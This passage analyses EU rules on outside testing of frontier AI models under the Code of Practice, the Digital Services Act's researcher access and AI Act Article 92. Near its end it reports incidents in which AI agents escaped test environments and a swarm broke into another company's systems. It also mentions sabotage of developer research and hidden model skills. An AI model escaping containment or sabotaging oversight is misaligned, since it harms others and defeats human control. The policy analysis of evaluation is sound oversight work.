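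A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. For an exempt risk, the developer also doesn't have to provide free access after release.

The new model has to pass three tests:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
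2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, both of general ability and of ability related to the risk. The developer can ignore a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The exemption is sensible for small updates. If a developer only fixes a model's tendency to give overlong answers, making evaluators repeat four weeks of tests would waste time they could spend on a new flagship model.

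But the developer makes this comparison. Lightweight benchmarks may miss an ability that appears only in long tasks with good tools, such as the university group's break-in, and a difference nobody has looked for doesn't count as "known". An outside evaluator would be well placed to find it, but the exemption excludes outside evaluators. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information, but the developer sets that margin too.

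A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify even if no outsider tested it, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Today's strongest models are far more capable than any model from early 2025, so this exception mostly affects weaker ones.

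The Code seems to prevent a developer from advancing in small steps by comparing each model with the one before. A model released under the exemption hasn't completed the full assessment, so it shouldn't serve as a reference itself. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped assessment. The exemption itself doesn't require the developer to take the newer model off the market in the meantime.

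### Cost, staff time and delay

Companies objected to these duties while experts were still drafting them. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that the draft went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" by expecting developers to supply time, engineering support, compute budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. At the time, companies gave selected assessors access under strict conditions. The paper proposed that the Code recognise other approaches after release, such as outside research and bug bounties. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies still called the external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft in March 2025.

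A developer that appoints one evaluator for each of the Code's four named risks has to run four test connections, prepare four sets of documents and find engineers to help, all in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may have few people who can set up secure access, and that they may have no time. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators, as companies do for other outside assessments, and using common standards such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that standard requirements could also let developers reuse evaluation results and documents in other countries.

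Delay is a harder problem. Twenty business days is four weeks, and a competitor may release a model in that time. The developer can avoid much of this delay by starting the outside tests alongside its own, on a nearly finished version. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change so much during those weeks that evaluators test something quite different from the released version. Repeating the most important tests on the final version should catch many such changes. The developer would have less freedom to make large changes in the last few days, but those are the changes outsiders most need to check.

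Bug bounties and research after release help find weaknesses in safeguards, but they can't replace pre-release tests because their results arrive too late to affect the decision to release.

The think tank interface recommended making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. It argued that this would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. This is a good long-term answer to the complaint that there aren't enough evaluators, but it doesn't help a developer that needs one next month.

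The appeal to existing norms is weaker now that Anthropic has given METR much deeper access by contract than the Code clearly requires. The final text also moved somewhat towards the companies' position, since it refers to "adequate" access, whereas the lobbying paper had objected to "non-restrictive" access. The flexibility they asked for is hard to separate from the vagueness that now allows weak compliance.

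### What signatories have supplied

There is little public evidence of compliance, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared companies' disclosures and survey answers with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. The table covers the four companies in that comparison that have signed the safety chapter. The time listed for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

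| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Test data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early version; depth not stated | Not kept | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only version, filters off | Not kept if the evaluator asks and it is feasible | After company review; no approval needed for tests of the released model |
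| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Query access, filters off | Not kept, unless agreed | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only version, filters off | Not kept | After company review |

None of the four reported giving outsiders activations or gradients. OpenAI's three weeks are at most 15 business days, and Anthropic's week is about five. xAI's answer clearly meets the example of 20 days, but xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them about it. xAI's answer also seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' finding that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

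Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a developer needs the evaluator's express permission to store or analyse test runs. OpenAI's evaluators instead had to ask it not to keep them, so an evaluator who didn't ask would not have been protected.

None of this proves a punishable breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute says developers have until August 2027 to bring such models into compliance. The other two models came out after the duties began to apply but about a year before the Commission could enforce them.

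More recent evidence is discouraging. SecureBio got its four days with OpenAI's Astra about a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began. SecureBio had already cut its tests to fit the schedule, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that four days were appropriate for the tests it ran. OpenAI might still have met its commitment if another qualified evaluator had longer to study the biological risks, and its model report to the AI Office should show whether one did. The Commission had little hands-on knowledge to compare such reports with, since in May 2026 it still depended on companies to offer it access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

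## Access rights that researchers can claim themselves

An evaluator whom a developer rejects under the Code of Practice has no procedure for making it reconsider, but European researchers who study large online services do. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, lets outsiders demand data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, sets out two routes. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can get the company's internal data. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company directly for data that is already public on the service, usually to analyse it in bulk.

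Article 40 is the closest working example of a legal right that an outsider can invoke to scrutinise a technology company, although neither route was written for testing AI models.

### How a vetted researcher gets internal data

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video platform steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. Each user sees a different selection, so the team needs internal records of what the platform recommended and what teenagers then watched. The topic qualifies under the DSA, whose list of "systemic risks" includes harm to minors and to public health.

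The team must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding and show that it can keep the data secure. It must explain why it needs these data for this period, and promise to publish its results free of charge. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for this route, suggests ways to prove some of this, such as employment contracts and a declaration of independence.

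The team applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in its own country or to the one in the country where the platform is established. Only the regulator where the platform is established can make the decision. For many platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey Report* (2025). It expects so many applications that it encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to start with their own regulator, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

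If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which states when access must begin and end and how the team will get the data.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application and send the request | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
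| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Start the mediation, if the regulator agrees to take part | Regulator and platform | 20 working days from the request for it |
| Finish the mediation | Regulator and platform | At most 40 working days |
| Give access | Platform | By the date in the request |

If every step takes the full time allowed and the platform supplies nothing until mediation ends, the team waits about 33 weeks. Even if the platform doesn't object, the team may wait 16 weeks for the regulator's decision.

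The platform can't simply refuse. It can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. In the dieting study, the platform might object that its records would reveal how it ranks videos, and offer to let the team analyse them on a secure server instead of taking a copy. Under the delegated regulation, commercial concerns may justify such precautions but don't automatically justify a refusal. The platform pays for any mediation, and the outcome doesn't bind the regulator.

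In Hohfeld's terms, the team holds a power that works through an intermediary. Once the team proves that it meets the conditions, the regulator must send the request and the platform must then supply the data. The Irish statute makes the regulator's duty slightly less clear. The Law Reform Commission's updated text, *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), provides that the regulator "may" designate a researcher who meets the conditions, whereas Article 40 uses "shall". EU law takes precedence over national law, so a qualified researcher whom the regulator rejected would have good grounds to challenge the decision.

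The rules require platforms to publish a contact point, a catalogue of their data and suggested ways of giving access. The catalogue needn't be complete, and researchers may request data that it omits. Article 40(7) requires platforms to "facilitate and provide access", and the delegated regulation specifies much of what this involves. Platforms must supply the codebooks and change records that researchers need to understand the data. They can't ban standard analysis tools or demand that researchers delete data unless the regulator's request says so. If researchers have to work in a secure environment, the regulator must require documents showing that the environment has enough computing power for the project.

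This is much more specific than the Code of Practice's "adequate" access. Article 40 also gives the platform no right to approve the results before publication, although the regulator can attach confidentiality terms to the access.

### The separate route to public data

Researchers who want only public data have fewer conditions to meet. They don't need to belong to a research organisation, and Article 40(12) expressly includes people who work for nonprofits. The platform must give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. A group studying election propaganda could use this route to collect millions of public posts through an API, a connection that lets software request data automatically.

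The platform itself decides whether a researcher qualifies. Unlike under Article 40(4), Coimisiún na Meán can't make a request on a researcher's behalf. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a rejected researcher can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission won't give an opinion on individual cases. It looks for signs of a wider failure and may then open proceedings, which could end long after the study is over.

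### The vetted route in its first year

Researchers were first able to apply for internal data on 29 October 2025. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch applied that day, as it describes in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* The group feared that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, were taking readers away from news sites. It asked Google for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary, according to its press release.

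The 80 working days for applications made on the first day ran out around the end of February 2026. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note written after the Irish regulator issued guidance that month, reported that the regulator had not yet sent any requests to platforms and mentioned one reported rejection. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access to study AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's own announcements from the first day show only that it had asked for access, so their statement is weak evidence that the route has produced data.

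A slow start doesn't prove that the design is bad. Matheson points out that the regulator has to assess a platform's security concerns, judge whether the research would help people understand a systemic risk, and apply data protection and copyright law. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) is more critical and describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to research under Article 40.

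### The fine against X

The public-data route has applied since 2023, so there is more evidence of how companies respond to it. The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were in breach.

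The case against X went furthest. The Commission published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to the failures on researcher access. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the researcher-access part of the decision concerned public data under Article 40(12), not internal data under Article 40(4), though the Commission noted several points at which X confused the two. Marsh leads AlgorithmWatch's technology research, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he and Seiling base their account on the Commission's reasons, which a US House committee published in January 2026.

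Those reasons make "undue delay" much more precise. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Commission treated a wait of more than two months as undue. The Commission also objected to X's practice of rejecting researchers who couldn't prove beyond doubt that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. It compared this to making someone prove that flour, butter and eggs can produce only one kind of cake. Platforms also can't require researchers to pay a fee, belong to an institution or be based in the EU.

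The Commission also said that qualified researchers may scrape public data (collect it automatically from the service's pages) without asking first. A platform can't impose a general ban on this in its terms of service. In Hohfeld's terms, researchers have a liberty to scrape and an immunity from having the platform take that liberty away through such a ban. Longpre and colleagues wanted something similar for AI testers but had to ask companies to promise it.

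X had until early March 2026 to change its system, and the decision stands unless the EU courts annul it. The process took 17 months from the preliminary findings to the fine, not counting any appeal. A researcher who wanted to study an election during that time would have needed to find help elsewhere.

### Suing the platform directly

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit based in Berlin, went to court instead. In 2024 it sued X over data for a study of online debate and elections in Germany. It lost because it had waited too long. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act soon enough, usually within one or two months of learning of the problem. But the court rejected X's objection that it could not hear such a claim in Germany.

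DRI sued again over data for research ahead of the Hungarian elections, with support from the Society for Civil Rights, another Berlin nonprofit. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give DRI public data through the API, without a quota, until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), writing from the winning side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, say the ruling confirms that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own and that researchers can sue where they are based.

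That makes it a claim-right in Hohfeld's sense, because the platform owes the duty to the researcher as well as to a regulator. Evaluators have no such claim under the Code of Practice. Having one makes a large practical difference. DRI got an order that covered one study and set a date and a technical specification, while the Commission was still waiting for X to fix its whole system.

The order has expired, so an appeal now could affect the precedent but could not take back DRI's access. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the ruling. Timing is also a problem if a platform doesn't reply, because a researcher may think she has to wait two months before the delay becomes undue, and by then a German court may consider the matter no longer urgent. She could argue that the court should count the time only from when the delay became unlawful, but suing earlier would be safer.

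Winning access to data doesn't guarantee that the data is good. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Scraping lets researchers check for such gaps by comparing what the company supplies with what appears on the screen. Similarly, an AI developer could give evaluators a version of a model that behaves differently from the one the public uses. Evaluators can check for this through ordinary public access, at least where the two versions are supposed to behave the same way.

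### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so researchers should be able to use Article 40 against the company from January 2027. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the label odd and explains that the DSA has no category for very large AI services.

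The label matters because OpenAI's count of 159.1 million EU users covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, and most conversations don't necessarily involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued since 2023 that the DSA could cover ChatGPT, suggest that the rest of the chatbot may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Their reading is plausible, but neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed it.

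Even on a narrow reading, vetted researchers could ask for information that no prompt would reveal, such as how ChatGPT chooses and ranks the sources it cites. The delegated regulation also mentions results from testing new features on some users before launch, and records of changes to content moderation. If the chat function is covered, a team studying mental health might ask what happened to conversations about self-harm when OpenAI tested a new safeguard.

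But Article 40 probably doesn't let researchers test a model. A platform can object that it doesn't have the requested data, and the delegated regulation gives nonexistent data as an example of a valid reason, which would include the results of a test nobody has run. Suppose a team asks how often ChatGPT's underlying model would help someone write malware if its refusals were removed. If OpenAI has already measured this, the team might ask for the results, though OpenAI could object on security grounds. If it hasn't, the team needs access to a version of the model without refusals, and a request for data is a poor way to get that.

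Researchers are unlikely to obtain a model's weights by arguing that the weights are themselves data. The regulation's examples of data are all records of users, content, transactions and company decisions, and OpenAI would have an unusually strong case that handing over its weights endangered a trade secret. The research would also have to concern systemic risks as the DSA defines them. These include risks to public security, but a study of whether a model can sabotage its developer's own research would be hard to fit within the definition.

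### What would carry over to model testing

Article 40's vetting would work well for AI evaluators. Its conditions on independence, funding and security resemble those that the Code of Practice sets for evaluators, but a public authority applies them, so a developer couldn't reject a critic by interpreting its own criteria strictly. The requirement to be free of commercial interests would need more thought, because some competent evaluators sell tests to developers. A rule against business with the developer under test would exclude fewer of them than a rule against all commercial work.

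The intermediary would also help evaluators who fear they won't be invited back. Under Article 40, the regulator makes the demand and decides any dispute, so the researcher doesn't have to negotiate with the company that holds the data. The duty to propose an alternative would be particularly useful, because a developer that thought a helpful-only version was too dangerous to share would have to offer another way to answer the researcher's question, such as supervised testing at its offices.

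The deadlines would have to be much shorter for AI models. Eighty working days is four times the testing period that is appropriate for most risks under the Code, and it covers only the decision on the application. By then the developer would probably have released the model. Developers would also have to give notice of coming releases, much as platforms must publish a catalogue, because outsiders can't apply to test a model they don't know exists.

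The largest differences between Article 40 and a right to test models come from what the evaluator receives. Once a platform has prepared a dataset for one team, it can give it to a second at little extra cost. If 50 teams each need a model for 20 days, the developer may need 50 times the computing capacity, and all 50 teams will have questions for its engineers. Article 40 sets no limit on how many researchers can qualify, but a right to test models would need either a limit or a rule for deciding who goes first.

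Unlike a dataset, a model can change while researchers study it, because the developer may update it, and the connection to it can fail or slow down at any time. The delegated regulation's requirement of "appropriate and sufficient" computing power is a useful start, but a request to test a model would also have to specify the version, the number of runs and the deadline for repairing a broken connection. These details would make the right easier to enforce, because a court can easily tell whether an API has a quota, as in DRI's case, but would struggle to decide whether an engineer had been helpful enough.

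Helpful-only models are also harder to secure than personal data. Regulators can keep personal data on a secure server and control what leaves it, but those controls can't stop a user from remembering dangerous instructions that a helpful-only model can produce.

### The missing right over frontier models

No enacted law appears to give outside evaluators a comparable power over frontier models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model, but those experts can't start an evaluation themselves. Signatories of the Code of Practice choose their own evaluators. California's new laws concern the people who audit AI systems. Illinois will require developers to obtain audits but won't give any particular auditor the right to conduct one.

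Several proposals contain parts of such a right. Longpre and colleagues want independent reviewers to assess requests for research access, but within programmes that companies would join voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would let evaluators ask for more access once they are embedded. Under Apollo Research's rule, outsiders would normally get the same access as the developer's own testers, but the rule doesn't determine which outsiders get it. The think tank interface would make outside assessment the default, though a developer could still choose which qualified assessor to appoint.

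A legislature could combine these ideas with Article 40's procedure. In a hypothetical timetable, the AI Office might accredit evaluators for two years at a time to avoid vetting them again for every model. Developers would notify accredited evaluators 40 working days before a release. Evaluators would have 5 days to apply, the office 10 days to choose among them and set the terms, and the developer 5 days to set up the connection. That would leave 20 days for testing.

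This would work only if the office could judge technical disputes within days, and the Irish regulator's experience with data requests is not encouraging. Developers would also object that a competitor outside the EU could release its models without waiting. Applying the law to every model sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, could partly address this objection, but the law would still not cover models sold only elsewhere.

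A right of access that began on the day of release would be easier to introduce. Measure 3.5 of the Code already provides for some evaluators to have free access after release. A statute could instead give access to every accredited evaluator who met published criteria, up to a fixed amount of computing power, and let evaluators go to court if the developer refused them. This access would come too late to stop a bad release, but it would let evaluators investigate models that developers would prefer them to leave alone.

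## Government powers to demand access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to open a general-purpose model for testing, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the developer must then supply. Outside experts may run the tests, but they can only request access themselves, since the Commission alone has the right to demand it.

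The European Commission also had no power to demand access to a model until August 2026, so it had to ask. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

### How Article 92 works

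The European Commission's official text, *Article 92*, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using either.

One ground for evaluating a model is to check whether its developer complies with the EU AI Act. The AI Office can use this ground only if the information it has requested under Article 91 isn't enough. For example, if it asked how a developer had tested a model for biological risks and received a summary with no results, it could test the model itself.

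The other ground for access is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It applies only to models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, but the AI Office doesn't have to request information first. In its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to treat access as a last resort. The Act supports that for compliance checks but not for investigations of systemic risk, although CCIA Europe also points to a general rule that the AI Office may request only strictly necessary data.

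An investigation of systemic risk may follow a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If at least three members ask, the panel's chair may have its secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from stakeholders. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. An evaluator with alarming results from black-box tests could therefore try to persuade panel members that the model needs further investigation, though the AI Office would still decide whether to investigate.

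Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could prevent wasted work. For example, if the developer has already run the planned test on an early checkpoint, the AI Office might ask for the results and repeat only the most important part on the final version. Article 92 sets no time limit for the dialogue, but a developer can't use it to stall for long because the AI Office can end it by requesting access.

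The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for not providing access. In Hohfeld's terms, the Commission holds a power.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release or require a developer to postpone a launch during an evaluation. The Commission would have to learn of the model early and evaluate it quickly for its findings to affect the decision to release.

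### What refusing would cost

A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

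Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can challenge the final decision in the EU courts. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The long period makes it hard for a developer to avoid a fine by delaying, but it doesn't speed up access to the model.

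A single fine also doesn't grow while the developer refuses to comply. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the Commission's consultation, asked for clear rules on periodic penalty payments, which build up until the company complies. The Digital Services Act has such rules. The final regulation mentions these payments but doesn't specify their grounds, procedure or amounts.

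In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must have prima facie evidence of a breach of the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Refusing access could count as the breach, but the Commission would still have to show the risk without having tested the model. It might rely on incident reports or on tests of the public version.

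CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows interim measures against AI systems but not against the general-purpose models they run on, and that an implementing regulation can't add a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission kept the provision, so a developer that receives such an order may well challenge it in court on those grounds.

### How the regulation makes access usable

Article 92 describes access only briefly, as being through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have disputed what that covers. Regulation 2026/1755 is much more detailed and amounts to a duty to facilitate access. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

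The Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, the parts of the model covered, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum performance requirements, including latency (how long each answer takes) and throughput (how much work the connection can handle in a given time).

Whether experts can complete a test may depend on throughput, the number of tokens the connection handles per second. Suppose the Commission's experts have ten days to do 300 runs of a hacking test, each using 5 million tokens. They need 1.5 billion tokens, or about 1,740 a second. At 200 tokens a second, the same runs would take 87 days. The developer would have given access in both cases, but the experts could finish on time only with the faster connection. If the Commission's decision requires 1,800 tokens a second, the Commission can also measure whether the developer has complied.

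The access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. Experts could use the weights to retrain the model and test for hidden skills. They could examine the hosting infrastructure to check that they are testing the model customers use. Changing the system's state probably covers experiments like the one in which Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning as it worked.

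The list also includes "all levels of access granted to employees". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this standard varies between developers, PPC Land reported. It does vary, since a company that gives five engineers access to its weights has different levels of access from one that gives it to fifty. But the list isn't exhaustive, so a developer can't avoid handing something over by denying it to its own staff. The final text also ties access to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't justify taking the weights to answer a question it could answer through an API.

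The developer must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. This may be the regulation's most useful sentence for testers, because the Commission doesn't have to foresee every obstacle. A query limit, a filter that blocks prompts about pathogens or an automatic account suspension could breach the duty. "Other" constraints could include a rule that company staff must sit in on every test. An outage lasting most of the week would be material, but a ten-minute one probably wouldn't.

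The March draft required access "in a timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Neither Digital Watch's nor PPC Land's account of the draft mentions minimum performance or the ban on impeding constraints, so the Commission probably added both after the consultation.

Unlike the Code of Practice, the regulation doesn't list engineering support or computing power among the things a developer must supply. The Commission could try to include them among the conditions in its decision. It could also argue that a developer's failure to answer a request to repair the connection is a constraint that impedes the evaluation. It can use Article 91 to request test reports and other documents.

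Finally, the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Uuk supported this because a developer that watches the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs for security and to comply with other laws, and suggested running tests in a controlled environment instead. Both concerns are reasonable, and an order could address both, for example by barring the developer from recording prompts and answers but letting it record who logged in. The final text permits something like this, since the Commission may require logging to stop only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It also drops the draft's requirement that developers "remove" logging measures as well as disable them.

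### Which criticisms the Commission accepted

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The Future of Life Institute supported the draft's broad access, its rule on logging and its interim measures, all of which the Commission kept. The Institute also made seven recommendations, and the table covers the four that would most affect an evaluation.

| Issue | March draft | What the institute wanted | Final regulation |
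|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts from the previous 12 months | No current ties to any developer; public declarations covering three years; 12 months' wait before taking a job with one | Partly met: experts must declare their interests, but there is no waiting period |
| Length of the evaluation | No rule | Enough time for the model's complexity and risk, with extensions | Not met |
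| Versions without safeguards | Not mentioned | Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not met in words |
| Publication of results | No rule | A summary of the findings, with trade secrets removed | Not met |

Experts must now declare anything that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any developer, not only the one whose model is being tested. It may dismiss an expert whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence.

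The regulation requires the declarations of scientific panel members to be published, but not those of other experts. It also doesn't stop an expert from joining the developer the week after the evaluation ends. The institute wanted a waiting period because an expert hoping for such a job might soften a finding. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

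A strict ban on evaluators who have agreements with developers would leave the Commission with few experienced testers. METR and Apollo Research have such agreements because that was the only way to get deep access. The institute accepted part of this argument and wanted past ties disregarded until August 2028, so that people could leave AI companies and become evaluators. The final text lets the Commission decide case by case, which is sensible while the field is small but depends heavily on the Commission's judgement.

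Developers also gained a limited say in the choice of experts. CCIA Europe had complained that developers couldn't formally object to an expert. They may now send the Commission "reasoned observations", and the Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This high standard makes it hard for a developer to remove a critic. Under Transluce's pilot, by contrast, OpenAI approves every participant.

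The lack of a rule on how long access must last matters less than it would in a contract, because the Commission sets the conditions of access. A developer can't offer only four days and leave the testers to cut their plans. The developer can ask for more time to set up the access, but the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. Testers could still run short of time if the Commission were in a hurry or had too few staff.

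It is more troublesome that the regulation doesn't mention versions without safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. If the developer's employees use a helpful-only version, the Commission can request it as part of employee-level access. The Commission could also obtain the weights and try to train the refusals out. The regulation gives access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation, but if no helpful-only version exists, it's doubtful whether that includes one the developer would have to build.

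The most serious omission is probably the lack of a duty to publish. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and observe the professional secrecy that binds EU officials. The regulation doesn't stop the Commission from publishing a redacted summary, but it doesn't require one. An expert might therefore see a model's weights, find a serious danger and be unable to tell anyone except the Commission. METR sees less at Anthropic, but its contract lets it publish its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic redacted.

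The Commission accepted little of the rest. The final regulation doesn't extend interim measures to the period after proceedings open, add a specific rule protecting the identity of companies that complain about their AI supplier, or let civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings.

### Outside experts act for the Commission

An outside evaluator can take part in three ways. It can answer a public call for experts, after which the Commission may put it on a standing list and appoint it later without another competition. The Commission can also directly appoint a member of the scientific panel, or hire a company through its ordinary contracting procedures. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from EU countries or associated ones such as Norway, so American or British specialists would more likely need one of the other two routes.

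Once appointed, an evaluator may get better access than any contract has yet provided, but it holds none of the access rights itself. If its access fails, the evaluator has to tell the Commission, which can then enforce its decision against the developer. An evaluator also can't make the Commission start an evaluation of a model it thinks needs testing. Its position is weaker than that of a vetted researcher under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, because a regulator must act on a researcher's application if it meets the conditions, while Article 92 of the AI Act says only that the AI Office "may" evaluate a model.

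Because the Commission decides whom to appoint again, evaluators needn't fear that a developer who dislikes their report will exclude them from the next official evaluation. They might start trying to please the Commission instead, and the regulation partly accounts for this by making previous appointments a factor in assessing an expert's independence. But the Commission has less reason than a developer to want a model to look safe.

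### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the power to run evaluations alongside powers to request documents, demand corrective steps and issue fines. So far the Commission has relied on asking questions.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office, so he probably has better access to the documents. Some of the questions concerned safety, including how developers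 use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been, which models were involved or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations.

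By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It may have done so without the public knowing, since it may not have to announce such a demand and its experts couldn't reveal one. But Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission was still gathering facts.

Starting with questions makes sense for a compliance check, since the AI Office must find that a developer's information is insufficient before it can demand access to the model. It is harder to justify legally for the escaped agents, because a swarm of agents that breaks into another company's systems looks like a systemic risk, which the AI Office could investigate without waiting for answers. Practical reasons may explain the delay better, since a regulator that demands a model's weights needs secure computers and staff who know how to examine the model.

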